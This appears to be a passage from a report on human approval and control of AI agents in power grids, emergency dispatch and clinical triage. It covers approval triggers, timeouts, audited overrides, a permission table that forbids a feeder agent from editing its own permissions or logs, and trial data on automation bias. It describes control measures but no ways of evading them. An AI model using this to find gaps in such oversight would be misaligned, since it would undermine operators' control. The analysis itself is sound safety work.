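Some commands will be too risky for the agent to issue alone and too useful to ban. For these, designers have to decide what triggers a request for approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule with three triggers:

*ask if the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, or the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds the agent's budget*

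The first trigger is the weakest because, if the estimate comes from the model, the model may be confident even when it has misread a rare situation. The six agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when approval is needed. The feeder agent's rules should therefore use facts that other software can check, such as how many customers would lose power.

Judging whether an action is reversible by its consequences is safer than judging it by whether the command can be undone. An operator can close a feeder's switch seconds after an AI agent opens it, but the harm to someone who depended on the power may be permanent.

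An approval request should give the approver the reason for it. Joshi's checklist puts the surrounding software's reason first. The model's argument for the action can come lower down, since a fluent argument may persuade someone who has not yet looked at the facts. Zhou and Zhang would also have the request show whether a less intrusive alternative exists. A request to cut off a feeder should list the customers affected, the other feeders that would serve the purpose, the time remaining, and what will happen if nobody replies. The utility also has to keep requests few enough that people read them.

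An approval should cover one exact action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the proposed action, including all its settings, and carries out that snapshot if a person agrees. While it waits, the agent can work on other tasks but can't alter the action. However, conditions can change after the snapshot is saved. Suppose an operator approves cutting off feeder 4, and a minute later a fallen tree disables the feeder that would have carried the hospital's load. *Faramesh* (2026) deals with this by treating approval as new information and running the full permission check again. *Right to History* (2026) also rechecks permissions after approval. A system that controls physical equipment should both freeze the action and recheck conditions after approval.

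The process, rather than office convenience, should set how long the system waits:

*longest safe wait = time until harm − time to carry out the action − safety margin*

If an overloaded transformer can last 30 minutes, switching takes two minutes and the engineers want a margin of eight, the operator has 20 minutes to answer. If no time is left after subtracting the switching time and the margin, human approval can't work, and people have to decide in advance by choosing a rule.

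Designs differ on what should happen when nobody responds to a request in time. *Right to History* treats silence as a refusal. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) either ends the task or keeps it on hold, whichever the organisation has chosen. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suspends the agent until somebody responds. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) is the most adaptable of these designs. It gives each request a deadline, after which silence leads to a default set beforehand in the policy, so someone still has to work out which default is safe.

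### When stopping is dangerous

The six agencies recommend that an agent in an uncertain situation stop and refer the matter to a person. This is good advice for an agent about to delete a hospital's old records, because a delay would do little harm and a mistaken deletion could be permanent. The guidance mainly concerns office computer systems, where many risky actions are like this. For physical plants, the agencies refer readers to their separate advice on operational technology. They also recommend that systems keep partly working when something fails.

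Some ventilators adjust the patient's oxygen automatically, using a sensor that is often clipped to the finger. If the clip falls off, the automatic adjustment has to end, but the machine must keep pushing air into the patient's lungs. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) calls the state a device enters after such a fault its "fallback mode" and stresses that the safe response differs between patients and settings. The ventilator could hold its last oxygen setting or move to a preset one while an alarm calls a nurse. Too little oxygen may quickly harm an adult with pneumonia, while too much can damage a premature baby's eyes, so doctors and engineers have to choose the fallback beforehand for each kind of patient.

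A collapsing power grid leaves even less time to ask for approval. Load shedding has to start before anyone could reply, so waiting for an answer would amount to doing nothing. Rausand notes that in some situations a safe state exists only while something keeps controlling the process. This applies to both the ventilated patient and the grid.

Stopping halfway through a job can also be dangerous. To move customers from one feeder to another without a power cut, the agent briefly connects the two feeders and then separates them. If its permission expires between the two steps, the feeders stay connected for longer than the few seconds engineers intended, and a fault on one could disconnect both. Permission to start such a sequence should include permission to finish or reverse it.

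For an ambulance, the better default is often to act. If software proposes sending a crew to a possible heart attack and no dispatcher responds within a minute, sending the crew will usually do less harm than waiting, provided another crew remains available. After that minute, the arrangement changes from human in the loop to human on the loop. The agency should say so openly, because on a busy night most approvals might happen by default.

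If every command has to pass through the checkpoint for approval and the checkpoint goes offline, nobody can switch anything. CSF Tools' *AC-3* reproduces a note on operational technology in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises that access controls should not harm the performance of the equipment. The utility could design the system so that when the checkpoint fails, the agent loses its authority, human operators keep a separate route to the switches, and the protective relays keep working as before.

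### Emergency override

Strict limits will sometimes block the right action, so NIST's *SP 800-53 Revision 5.1*, a catalogue of security controls, includes an "audited override". When there is a threat to life or to a critical service, people in specified roles can bypass the normal access controls under conditions the organisation has defined, and the system records what they do. Hospitals often call this "breaking the glass". For example, a doctor treating an unconscious stranger can open a record the system would normally withhold, and is later asked to explain why.

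NIST applies similar reasoning to emergency accounts, which an organisation can activate quickly by skipping some of the usual approvals. These accounts should shut off automatically after a set period, because an administrator may forget to disable them. NIST exempts accounts of last resort, which people use when the network is down, because they must work whenever an emergency happens. It also advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. At night, for example, a control room's second approver may be at home and slow to reach.

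Overrides need to be audited. The record should show who used the override, what they did and what the system displayed at the time, and it should be stored where the agent can't alter it. Someone other than the user should review it within days. If operators override the limits every evening, either the limits are wrong or the staff have stopped taking them seriously.

People should control the override, and a person or an independent instrument should declare the emergency. NIST allows for systems that adjust users' privileges automatically in an emergency, and a utility might want to widen its agent's permissions during a storm. If the agent's own assessment triggered the change, the agent would in effect be granting itself permissions. The override also should not apply to every safeguard. An operator may need to skip the second approval for a feeder, but should not be able to bypass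 the interlock that protects a crew on the line.

### The feeder agent's permissions

The table gives one possible set of limits for the feeder agent. Its four levels of authority resemble those in *CAGE-1* (2026), which divides actions into those an organisation can automate, those that need confirmation, those that need dual approval, and those it should never delegate.

| Action | Authority | Enforcement | If nobody answers |
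|---|---|---|---|
| Read loads, forecast demand and draft switching plans | Alone | Read-only account | No approval needed |
| Move customers to a feeder with spare capacity, without a power cut | Alone, up to four times in any 60 minutes | Separate program rejects any move that would overload a line | No approval needed |
| Cut off a feeder with no critical customers for up to an hour | One approval | Switch controller requires an operator's electronic signature | A fixed-rule controller cuts off the next feeder on a list that people approved in advance |
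| Restore power to a line after a fault | One approval | Same | The line stays off |
| Cut off whichever feeder supplies the dialysis clinic | Two approvals | Signatures from two different people | The clinic keeps its power, and the fixed-rule controller uses the next feeder on the list |
| Restore power to a line that a repair crew has locked off | Never | Interlock, and the crew's padlock on the switch | Not applicable |
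| Change relay settings, the list of critical customers, its own permissions or its logs | Never | Agent's account has no access | Not applicable |

Restoring power after a storm can be dangerous because somebody may be standing next to a fallen wire. An operator should check the crews' reports before approving it, and if the operator doesn't answer, the line should stay off. For an overloaded transformer, the default is to act, because doing nothing could destroy the transformer and black out every feeder it supplies. If the operator doesn't answer within 20 minutes, a simple controller cuts power to a district using a list that people drew up earlier, so the agent never chooses the district.

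The clinic needs more protection because a dialysis machine pumps the patient's blood through a filter outside the body, usually for about four hours a session. If the power fails, staff can return the blood by turning the pump by hand, but they have several patients and limited time. A warning of even 15 minutes would make a power cut much less dangerous. The second approver should therefore phone the clinic to confirm that the patients are off the machines or that a generator is running, which would add more protection than checking the same screen as the first approver.

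Suppose the substation catches fire and firefighters need the clinic's feeder off immediately. The operator should use the override to cut the power without waiting for anyone else, then phone the clinic straight afterwards. Auditors would then examine whether the fire justified the override.

The clinic doesn't always stay on the same feeder, which is a harder problem. On a hot evening the agent might move part of feeder 7, including the clinic, onto feeder 9, which it may do alone because nobody loses power. A rule that protects "feeder 7" would then protect the wrong line, and a single operator could approve cutting off feeder 9 without realising that patients were on it, even though each step complied with the rules. To prevent this, the program that checks commands has to trace the network from the clinic's meter back to the substation every time, using the actual positions of the switches.

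Feeder 9 might also have a relay that disconnects it automatically when the grid's frequency falls, while feeder 7 has none because it normally supplies the clinic. Moving the clinic to feeder 9 would then have exposed it to a power cut that no one has to approve, even though the move looked harmless. The utility should bar the agent from moving critical customers onto feeders with these relays, and the same program can enforce that rule.

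Even then, the limits protect only the customers on the list. A patient who started dialysis at home last week may get power from feeder 4, which the agent can cut off with one approval. Until the patient, the hospital or the equipment supplier tells the utility, neither the agent nor the person approving its request can know that the patient is at risk.

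## Whether human approval catches machine errors in time

An approval step prevents harm only if the operator notices that the machine's proposal is wrong, knows what to do instead, and responds in time. People who favour oversight expect trained staff to do this often enough to justify the delay, while sceptics expect staff to approve nearly everything or to overrule the machine when it is right.

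### The sceptics' case

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automating a plant can make the operator's remaining work more difficult. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. By then the operator may be out of practice, and may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Manual operators also keep a mental picture of what the plant is doing, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to build one, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

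Even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge thought it a more serious problem that a company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it, which she called "an impossible task". If the computer considers more factors in less time than a person can, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

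When a human operator fails to catch a machine's error, the operator often gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that the operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and part of the reactor core melted. Headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank and were misled. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation.

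Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can get around by adding someone who approves everything. Fourteen stress that staff can use their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green concluded that most research suggests people can't do what these policies expect. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode advice to release defendants, which led to more detentions. London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate, but child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm.

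A human reviewer may also serve purposes other than catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles: correcting mistakes, keeping things going when the system fails, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected, taking responsibility, standing in for human values, slowing the process down, preserving a job, and helping people use the system. A nurse who kindly explains a triage decision to a family may catch no errors. Legislators rarely specify which role they want, and often assume that adding a person will combine the strengths of human and machine.

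Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, whose software accused people of fraud and could start taking money from their wages without anyone checking. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers probably helped, although the two sets of cases may have differed. Even with review, the error rate was too high for the process to be safe.

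### How review can add errors

The earlier test of whether supervision helps can be rewritten to give the error rate after review. With *p* as the machine's error rate (previously *e*), and *c* and *w* again as the shares of its errors corrected and of its correct outputs wrongly overridden, the result is:

*final error rate = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w*

The first term covers the errors the reviewer misses, and the second covers the ones the reviewer adds. In the earlier example, the machine is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 3% of the machine's correct outputs, about three times the break-even share, the final error rate is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0394. Review would then raise the error rate from 2% to 3.9%. In 10,000 decisions, the reviewer would fix 100 errors and make 294 new ones.

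A reviewer who approves everything catches no errors and introduces none, so the error rate stays at 2% and the review only adds delay. Automation bias can therefore make review useless. Review can also do harm when reviewers trust their own judgment too much. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulated nurses using AI. It started with a simpler formula that multiplies the nurse's reliance on the AI by the AI's error rate. That formula leaves out the mistakes nurses make when they reject good advice, so the paper added a second model of the joint decision.

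*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, October 2026) shows how large *w* can be. Thirteen clinicians diagnosed 100 images of patients' eardrums, first alone and three months later with an AI's suggestions. The AI was right about the main diagnosis in 95% of the images. Its suggestions raised the accuracy of the ear specialists, who were professors, from 78.7% to 89.7%, and the trainees gained more.

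The study presents this as a success for AI support, and it is one compared with a clinician working alone. A hospital deciding whether the AI needs a reviewer would instead compare the professors' review with the AI alone, and the review raised the error rate from 5% to 10.3%. By the formula, the professors must have ended up rejecting between 6% and 11% of the AI's correct answers, depending on how many of its errors they caught. When clinicians in the study rejected a suggestion that conflicted with their first diagnosis, their final answer was right only 31.7% of the time.

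The study may make the AI look better than it is. The same two specialists labelled both the training and test images, so the AI was tested against the judgment of the people it had learned from. The researchers also dropped every image on which the two disagreed, which excluded the ambiguous cases where a second opinion would be most useful. The clinicians spent a median of three seconds on each image, although they were allowed a minute.

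### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Researchers often plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. No hospital would keep a product that was wrong that often, but rarer errors might be even harder to catch, since frequent ones should have made the radiologists more suspicious.

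Sources that appear to support a wrong answer can make it more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to.

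Those are small numbers, but they suggest that a bad proposal could be approved if the request includes a convincing citation. Explanations may not prevent this. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Time pressure can worsen the harm from bad AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI support. In 67 of them, the experts moved their estimate across a cut-off to agree with the AI, which corrected 29 assessments and made 38 wrong. They accepted bad advice roughly 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were under pressure.

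Clinicians can also trust the machine too little. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Participants with AI suggestions included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for those without and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. When a participant was wrong at first and the AI was right, the participant corrected the answer in only 85 of 178 cases. Just one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

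In other trials, too, doctors gained only part of what the AI could contribute. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant benefit from giving physicians GPT-4, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues), the clinician and the AI each assessed a case before the AI compared their answers. This helped, but the clinicians still did not surpass the AI.

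| Trial | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, general diagnosis | 75% | 85% and 82%, in two versions | 90% |
| Yi and colleagues, ear specialists | 78.7% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Yi and colleagues, junior trainees | 54.4% | 86.6% | 95.0% |

These comparisons favour the AI, because someone had already chosen the images or written out the relevant facts. An emergency nurse has to get the facts from a patient who may be confused or in pain, so the comparisons don't show how well AI performs in real emergencies. Still, the pattern is common enough to worry about. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 healthcare studies, which found that human-AI teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone less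 often than expected.

Some reviewers resist bad advice well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. That rate is low partly because the AI was wrong only 120 times. Pathologists became less accurate by adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 observations, or 10% of the AI's errors, a far lower rate than among the radiologists reading mammograms.

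### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in emergency dispatch, conducted before today's language models. The trial tested software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen and flagged possible cardiac arrests. The software processed 169,049 calls between September 2018 and December 2019. When it flagged a call, a computer decided at random whether the dispatcher would see an alert.

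The researchers excluded false alarms and some other calls, then compared 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests when they were shown the software's alert and 90.5% when they were not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The alerts did not make dispatchers faster either, even though the software detected an arrest about 20 seconds before the dispatcher did on average.

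Across all the calls it processed, the software flagged 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But in 22 of the 318 confirmed arrests with a visible alert, the dispatcher never recognised the arrest, so dispatchers failed to act on 6.9% of these correct alerts.

Dispatchers had a reason to hesitate, because only 17.8% of the alerts were correct, which meant between four and five false alerts for each real cardiac arrest. If they had acted on every alert, they would have identified 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, which might be acceptable on a quiet night but too many on a busy one. The software also gave no reason for an alert, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so dispatchers had little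 to help them tell correct alerts from false ones.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review from November 2025, reports that call-takers still fail to recognise up to 25% of cardiac arrests during the initial call. It cites an analysis of 108,607 past calls from Copenhagen as evidence that machine learning could help. Past calls can show what the software would have flagged, but not whether a dispatcher would have acted on the alert, which was the weak point in the trial.

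### When requests arrive together

Even an excellent reviewer can handle only so many requests. If a system sends 600 an hour and each takes a minute to judge, that is enough work to keep ten reviewers busy without a break. Ten would still fall behind, because requests arrive unevenly and reviewers can't work ahead when it's quiet. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary around one minute as simple queueing models assume, the average wait is about 41 seconds with 11 reviewers and 13 seconds with 12.

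One emergency can set off many requests for approval at once. Suppose a team of 12 reviewers can clear 12 requests a minute and normally receives 10. If requests triple to 30 a minute for half an hour, 540 will be waiting at the end, and the newest will wait 45 minutes. Once requests return to the normal rate, the team will reduce the queue by only two a minute and need four and a half hours to clear it.

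A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected as many as 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation spiked and a backlog formed, and in some cases the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over and park.

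Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, the number of staff or how long the cars waited, so readers can't tell how far demand exceeded the team's capacity. Waymo says the confirmation rule dated from early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Part of its remedy for slow approval is to rely on approval less, by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

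Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Staff may have to move certain cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately. A grid operator who approves switching requests one at a time could face the same problem.

### What defenders would change

Defenders of human approval can reply that most of these failures come from bad working arrangements. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety depends on people's ability to vary what they do, and that engineers too often treat this ability as a defect. Defenders can also point to the other roles that Crootof and colleagues list, such as taking responsibility for the decision. An agency that keeps a reviewer for that reason should still find out how many errors the reviewer adds.

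Training helps people benefit from AI more than it protects them from its mistakes. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with 60 physicians trained in AI. Those who had a language model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without, according to Bentegeac and colleagues. Another trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult the model. Those who received advice with serious errors deliberately added scored significantly lower than the others, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

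A warning about the particular case may work better than a general one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians judged six cases, and ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light based on how three other AI models rated each piece of advice. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The traffic light may account for most of the improvement, because a face-matching experiment, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found no advantage in telling people how accurate the AI was. But if all the models make the same mistake, the light could be green for a dangerous answer.

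Fewer and better-timed requests would address both false alarms and overload. In a simulation of emergency triage, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tested a second model that hides the first model's poor predictions before staff see them. The human decisions were also simulated, so it is unclear how real nurses would respond. At a company like Waymo, one person could approve treating every dark traffic signal in a district as a four-way stop, so the cars would need to send fewer requests from individual junctions.

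Asking people to **judge the case before they see the machine's answer** has mixed support. Physicians in both the kidney and skin studies answered first. Wrong suggestions did almost no damage in the kidney study, but in the skin study physicians abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. The order made little difference in the trial by Everett and colleagues (preprint *From Tool to Teammate*), in which the AI gave its opinion first in one version and second in the other. Judging first also takes longer because the reviewer has to work through every case, so it is easier to justify for a few grave decisions than for 600 requests an hour.

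Practice and audits are the other remedies. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift or, if they can't, practise on a simulator. An agency can also measure *c* and *w* by adding test cases to the approval queue, much as airport security projects images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not require such a test. The tests should be infrequent, because Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failures were artificially increased. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the software must block the action.

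None of this helps when a failure takes only seconds. For those cases, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

### A trial that could settle the question

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that trials should compare physicians who use AI with physicians working alone, because AI is supposed to support physicians. That comparison can show whether to buy the AI. To show whether the AI's decisions need human approval, a trial must also include a group in which the AI acts without it.

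The Copenhagen design would need only one more group. When the software suspects a cardiac arrest, a computer would randomly assign the call to one of three groups. In the first, the dispatcher would get no alert. In the second, the dispatcher would get an alert and decide what to do. In the third, the software would send an ambulance immediately, and the dispatcher could cancel it. Researchers would measure how many patients survived, how soon someone started chest compressions, and whether other patients waited longer because crews were busy. This trial would be easier to justify ethically than a test of software that can refuse an ambulance.

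The size of the trial would depend on the effect researchers hoped to detect. They would need about 1,200 decisions in each group for the usual 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 2% from one of 3.9%, and about 10,800 in each group to detect an improvement from 2% to 1.5%. They would need more if each dispatcher handled many of the calls, since one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

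Researchers would learn little from ordinary calls about how well people catch rare errors. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, they would need about 4,800 calls to observe 96 errors, just enough to estimate *c*, the share of errors people catch, to within ten percentage points. They could collect errors faster by planting them in recorded calls and having dispatchers handle these during normal shifts, during night shifts when they are tired, and in a simulated surge. If dispatchers caught most of the errors on normal shifts but few during the surge, the agency could keep human approval for normal shifts and switch to preset rules when the queue grew too long.

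## How well AI systems perform in triage and control, and in rare cases

If human reviewers miss many of a machine's errors, the machine's own error rate matters more. People who want AI to have more autonomy cite a test in which a language model diagnosed emergency patients better than doctors did, while those who want it to have less cite one in which a chatbot told patients in danger to wait a day. Both results appeared in early 2026, and both can be right because the first test measured diagnosis and the second measured how well the chatbot judged urgency.

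### Language models and emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) each listed likely diagnoses at triage, at the first meeting with a doctor, and at admission. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely guess who had.

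At triage, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors, a difference of nine and 13 patients. By admission, when the records contained much more information, o1 scored 81.6% and the better doctor 78.9%. The 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, had a bolder title than the published paper.

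A triage nurse, however, mostly has to judge how long a patient can safely wait, and can do that without knowing whether severe pain comes from a kidney stone or an inflamed appendix. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often centre on triage and immediate management, and call their experiment a proof of concept. One expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* objected to a press release that described the task as making emergency room decisions.

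Another of the paper's experiments came closer to measuring under-triage. On 18 teaching cases, the researchers counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses each list included at the triage stage. o1-preview, an early version of o1, included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the doctors. The AI worked only from text, so it could not see signs such as grey skin or sweating. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and several generations of stronger models have followed, so a current model would probably do better on the same records.

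### The chatbot that told patients to wait

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. The tool had to choose among staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the right answers using published guidelines. No nurses or doctors took the same test, so the study doesn't show whether the tool did better or worse than people.

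The headline finding was that the tool under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 answers about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The tool under-triaged the patient in 28 of the 32 answers on asthma and five of the 32 on ketoacidosis. In a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it sent every patient to the emergency department. Across both sets, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. It also recommended seeing a doctor in 64.8% of answers where the right advice was to stay at home.

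Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also rewrote the cases as a patient might phrase them and changed the answer format. The table shows how many answers recommended going to the emergency department immediately, which was the official correct answer in all four cases. Where it gives two numbers, the two AI judges that sorted the written answers disagreed.

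| Case | ChatGPT Health | Newer models, original prompt | Newer models, patient's wording, written answer | Newer models, patient's wording, one-letter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
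| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The newer models improved on the original ketoacidosis result, at least with the original prompt. Their overall accuracy on the 60 cases was 81.8%, barely above ChatGPT Health's 80.0%. Changing the form of the answer mattered more than changing the model. The models under-triaged 21% of these emergencies when asked to answer with a letter, and 50% when asked to answer the same question in prose.

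Many of the prose answers were sensible. They told the diabetic patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The judges had to record this as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who audited some of the answers also disagreed with the official rating of the asthma case. So the 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot endangers people. The result still matters to any hospital that buys triage software, because the same model may be safer or less safe when it has to choose from four options than when it answers in a chat window, so the hospital has to test the version its nurses will use.

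### From test cases to live patients

A written case already contains the important facts, whereas real callers may leave them out. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of about 1,300 members of the public. Three language models, including GPT-4o, named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time when given written scenarios directly. People who discussed the same scenarios with those models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively, no better than people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. Newer models may ask better questions. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji cites this study and the ChatGPT Health test, and thinks human clinicians are still better than AI at real-world triage.

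Most hospital research on triage uses past cases. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) ran several language models on the cases of 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) used real triage conversations, which are a better test than tidy summaries. Past cases let researchers test a model on thousands of patients without risk, but researchers need a right answer for each case. If they use the nurse's rating, the model can never score better than the nurse. If they use what happened later, good treatment can make an urgent case look as if it was never urgent.

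Studies of live use are rarer. Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied three American emergency departments before and after nurses began to see an AI's suggested urgency level. Triage then identified more of the patients who later needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Other changes over the same period could explain part of the gain. Nurses also made the final decision, so the study supports using the tool only to advise them. In the randomised Copenhagen dispatch trial, the software detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but its alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' performance.

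### Grids, pumps and cooling plants

Researchers test learned controllers for power and water mostly in simulation, because a failed experiment on a real system could cut off a city's supply. Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which software agents try to keep a simulated grid from overloading as demand changes and lines fail, mainly by changing how lines connect at substations. In one 2020 contest, a hostile program deliberately disconnected lines. The best agents kept the grid running in scenarios where leaving it alone would have caused a blackout. A 2021 contest also scored agents on whether they warned a human operator before they failed, which is useful if a person is expected to take over.

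Simulated water networks have given similar results. Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth (2020) trained a controller to set pump speeds in two of them. The controller achieved more than 98% of the efficiency of the best conventional method and found its settings about twice as fast. The extra speed is a weak reason to accept a controller nobody can inspect if the waterworks can wait a few minutes for new settings.

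In 2018 Google let a learned controller directly run the cooling in some of its data centres, after two years in which a similar system had only made recommendations. The controller chose new settings every five minutes, a conventional control system checked them against fixed limits, and operators could take over at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. However, energy savings mostly reflect ordinary days, and a data centre heats up slowly enough for operators to correct a bad setting, whereas a power grid can collapse within seconds.

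Language-model agents have a shorter record, and researchers have mainly tested them on standard simulated power networks. The agent typically reads about an overload, runs a conventional power-flow program and proposes a fix. The program rejects physically impossible plans, so a good score is partly due to the program. Simulations also contain only the faults that people put into them. An agent that had practised only on power shortages would have been unprepared for the excess voltage that brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids in April 2025.

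### Why a good average can hide a dangerous system

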